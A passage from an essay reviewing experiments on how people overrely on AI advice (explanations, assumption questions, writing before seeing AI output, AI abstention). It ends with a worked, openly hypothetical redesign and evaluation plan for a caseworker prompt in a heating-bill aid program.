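| Put the user's contribution first | May raise d, but also raises c | People defend their first answer, which raises f |
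| Let the AI withhold advice | Removes the effort of weighing poor advice | People who need help have to manage alone |
| Slow down the direct answer | Makes accepting less attractive, but leaves the check as it was | People use another product |

### Making errors easier to see

*Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* tested AI suggestions with full, partial or no explanations in a route-finding experiment with 264 people and a proofreading experiment with 210. Partial explanations are meant to make people think to fill in the rest. They reduced overreliance compared with no explanation, but full explanations reduced it more, as the theory from the maze studies would predict.

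Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest that explanations failed in another experiment because one task was easy to do alone, and a harder task, taken from a law school admission test, came with explanations that were too complicated.

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, found that people relied less on a language model's wrong answers when it gave sources or when its explanation was inconsistent. A reader can notice a contradiction without knowing the subject, so a designer could generate two answers and highlight where they disagree. Sources may help less in everyday use, since Google users hardly ever clicked on the ones in AI summaries.

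### Asking a more specific question

AI tools that write long documents often start by showing a plan of the steps they will follow. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested whether questions about these plans help people find mistakes. Their 214 participants each reviewed five plans and the resulting drafts, such as a summary of a news article. Three of the five plans contained a planted mistake.

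One group picked a step and said what the AI had assumed in it, choosing from a list or writing their own answer. A second group named the most critical step and said what would happen if it failed or changed. A third group did both, and a fourth only clicked "Proceed". Everyone then wrote feedback on the plan and draft.

People who got the assumption question missed the fewest mistakes, and people who got the "what if" question missed the most. Only the difference between these two groups was significant. Ghosh and colleagues conclude that the assumption question reduced overreliance the most, but people who got it didn't do significantly better than people who got no question.

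Their adjusted analysis is hard to reconcile with the raw results. It puts the odds of accurate feedback 55 percent lower with the assumption question than with no question. But it also reverses the raw order of all four groups and shows people doing better on flawed plans than on sound ones, when the raw results show them doing worse. The analysis may have mistakenly modeled the odds of inaccurate feedback. If so, the assumption question more than doubled the odds of accurate feedback.

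Overall workload didn't differ significantly among the groups. People found the assumption question less demanding than the two questions together, but rated the two together as more helpful. In separate interviews, 12 people tried both questions and a version with no questions, and ten wanted at least one of the questions in everyday tools. One of the 12 called the assumption question "more annoying than helpful".

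The assumption question also came with possible answers written for each step, whereas the "what if" question used a template. The assumption question may therefore have done better because it was more specific, not because of the kind of thinking it required.

### Putting the user's work first

In the essay experiment by Su and colleagues, the writing mode unlocked once a language model found a position and an argument in the draft, and 98 of 107 people unlocked it. A timer is a poor substitute for this check, because 38 of the 60 people in the delay group whose writing mode unlocked had not yet written a position and an argument, and 16 of those had written nothing.

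After the essay, everyone judged eight AI-written passages without help. Half the passages misreported the evidence or drew a conclusion that didn't follow from it.

| | Ordinary chatbot | Argument first | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages sent to the chatbot | 3.4 | 7.7 | 5.4 |
| Share of the essay copied from the AI | 47% | 27% | 25% |
| Minutes spent writing | 23.3 | 28.0 | 27.6 |
| Minutes spent judging passages | 22.2 | 17.4 | 20.3 |
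| Flaws both found and correctly classified | 38% | 44% | 45% |

People who first had to develop an argument copied much less than those with the ordinary chatbot, but so did the delay group. The argument group also sent more messages, though a chatbot that guides people with questions naturally takes more turns.

The differences in the last row aren't significant, so there is no clear evidence that writing first made people better at judging AI text, but they judged it about as well in less time. Tiredness from writing doesn't seem to explain why they were faster, because the delay group wrote for just as long and still spent almost three minutes more on the passages.

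Writing first can also limit the new ideas people get from the AI. In *AI, Help Me Think—but for Myself*, people made slightly better investment decisions with an assistant that commented on their own reasons than with one that recommended funds, but the assistant that recommended funds gave them more new ideas.

### Letting the AI withhold advice

Weighing advice takes effort even when people end up ignoring it. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* tested whether people become more receptive to an AI's advice if it sometimes gives none. 455 people made eight financial decisions, such as choosing a credit card. They chose first, then saw the AI's advice and could change their choice. For about half the participants, the AI gave no advice on two of the first six decisions. Everyone got advice on the last two.

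| | AI always advised | AI sometimes gave no advice |
|---|---|---|
| Took the later advice: high self-rated skill | 38% | 53% |
| Took the later advice: everyone else | 73% | 68% |
| Mental burden (out of 5): high self-rated skill | 2.64 | 2.14 |
| Mental burden (out of 5): everyone else | 2.81 | 2.81 |

The 115 people who rated their own financial skill highest became more willing to take advice, while the others became slightly less willing, though that drop could be due to chance. The change depended on how skilled people thought they were, not on how often their first choices were right. The gaps in the advice seem to have prevented a decline. With constant advice, confident people who had chosen badly took the AI's suggestion 57 percent of the time early on and 41 percent later. With gaps, they took it 61 percent of the time early on and 67 percent later.

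The researchers attribute this to a lighter mental burden, but they estimate that the lighter burden accounts for only 2.3 percentage points of the 15-point difference in acceptance. Also, where one group got no advice, the other was advised to switch to a particular good option even if they had already chosen an equally good one, so confident users may have been reacting to pointless advice.

Confident users made better final choices when the AI sometimes gave no advice. However, the AI in this experiment never gave bad advice, and a design that makes people more receptive to advice could also make them accept more of an AI's mistakes.

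The experiment lasted about 15 minutes, but the paper also cites evidence from longer use. In a field study, radiologists in two of three departments found weighing the AI's results so demanding that they stopped considering them. Other research found that clinicians accept far fewer recommendations when they receive many. Clinicians could likewise start to ignore a reasoning prompt that works in its first week if it appears on every case.

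### Prompts that appear only when needed

One way to reduce the number of prompts is to adapt them to the person. *Open Questions Towards Skill Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (de Jong, 2026) points out that prompts to reason independently help some users more than others. Ghosh and colleagues suggest giving more structured questions to people who are less inclined to revise their first judgment. *Communications of the ACM* describes a study of 1,000 students in which a general willingness to think influenced how they dealt with ChatGPT's answers more than a wish to check a particular claim did. However, questionnaires are too weak a guide for adapting prompts to individuals.

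Adapting to what the user has done is more promising. The unlocking rule in the essay experiment does this by lifting its restriction once people have an argument. A tool can also adapt to the AI's answer, showing a question only when that answer is uncertain or its sources conflict. This makes each question more likely to be worth the effort.

People may take the absence of a question to mean that the answer is right, much as students in Skitka's flying task missed events when their automated aid didn't alert them. A designer can guard against this by adding questions about a few randomly chosen answers that seem safe. These questions would also show how many errors the trigger misses.

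### Cheaper thinking or a slower shortcut

Making a reasoning step easier may just lead people to think less, as it did in the film-choosing experiments. The experiments with AI advice were somewhat more encouraging. Full explanations worked better than partial ones, and the assumption question worked better than a more open-ended one. In both cases, the easier version pointed people towards the part that needed checking. A shorter question that doesn't do this may save effort without helping people catch more errors.

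Slowing down the direct answer could make people think more, but only if they keep using the tool. The essay experiment couldn't test whether they would. Some of the programming students with an AI teaching assistant did turn to another chatbot, and the foraging rule predicts more of this when an alternative is easy to reach.

A slower shortcut therefore makes most sense where people can't easily leave, as with a hospital's own software. In the meal experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, the people who enjoy thinking were the ones who liked the forcing designs less. This casts doubt on a suggestion in Communications of the ACM that people in high-stakes jobs may also accept forcing steps more readily because they tend to like thinking.

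A design can also look better than it is if it drives some users away. Suppose half of a tool's users catch 50 percent of the AI's errors and the other half catch 10 percent, for an average of 30 percent. If a delay drives away the second half, the average among the remaining users rises to 50 percent, although nobody is thinking any harder. So for most public chatbots, making the thinking easier seems safer.

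### Redesigning one prompt

Suppose a city uses an AI to recommend which households should get help with heating bills. Before accepting a recommendation, caseworkers have to explain in at least 30 words why it might be wrong. Many write the same sentence every time or switch to a general chatbot that the city also provides.

The new version shows a question only when the documents conflict or when two runs of the AI give different recommendations. A typical question would be "The payslip shows a monthly income of $1,450, but the bank statement shows $1,720. Which figure should count?" Both documents are open at the right place. The caseworker answers before seeing the recommendation, or skips the question with one click.

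Pointing to the conflict reduces the effort of checking and should help caseworkers correct more errors. Asking them only about doubtful cases means that more of the cases they check contain those errors. Hiding the recommendation until they answer stops them from copying it. The shortcut stays as fast as the one in the general chatbot, so they have little reason to switch to it.

The table uses invented figures for 1,000 cases. As in the earlier examples, a careful check corrects 75 percent of the AI's errors and changes 2 percent of its right answers to wrong ones.

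| | Doubtful cases | Other cases |
|---|---|---|
| Number of cases | 200 | 800 |
| Wrong recommendations | 60 | 20 |
| Errors corrected if caseworkers check them all | 45 | 15 |
| Right answers spoiled if caseworkers check them all | 2.8 | 15.6 |

Checking the other 800 cases would do slightly more harm than good, so even a conscientious caseworker can reasonably concentrate on the doubtful ones. The tool should still show the question for 40 of those 800, chosen at random, to find out what the trigger misses. If the old prompt took 40 seconds and the new question takes 25, the time spent on prompts falls from about 11 hours to 100 minutes.

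The new question could also make caseworkers miss errors it doesn't ask about. A caseworker comparing two incomes may not notice that the applicant has moved to another city. The test therefore needs some wrong recommendations with errors that the question doesn't point to. The city should plant these in practice cases, so that no household loses its grant. It should take the same measurements for a month before the change and at least two months after it.

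| Measure | How to take it | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Use when leaving is possible | Share of all cases that caseworkers handle with the tool, and share of questions they skip | Results improve only because careless users have left |
| Correction of wrong advice | Share of planted errors that caseworkers correct | They catch only errors that the question points to |
| Retention of right advice | Share of right recommendations that they keep | They assume that a question means the AI is wrong |
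| Time | Minutes per case, including time in other programs | The time they save on the prompt goes into another chatbot |
| Felt effort | Ratings after randomly chosen cases of how hard they thought, and separately of how difficult the case was | Effort falls and they correct fewer errors |

Caseworkers might improve over those months anyway, so the city should randomly choose half of them to keep the old prompt. The analysis should keep everyone in their original group, including people who stop using the tool. Each group would need to see about 90 planted errors for the study to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise from 30 to 50 percent in the share corrected. It would need more if a few people handle most of the cases.

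The new version changes several things at once, so a good result wouldn't show which change helped. A third group of caseworkers could get the new style of question on every case, comparing two details when nothing conflicts. If this group skips far more questions than the group that gets them only on doubtful cases, even though both find the questions equally easy, then caseworkers mainly object to questions that rarely change the result. If both groups skip few questions, the old prompt was probably just too much work.
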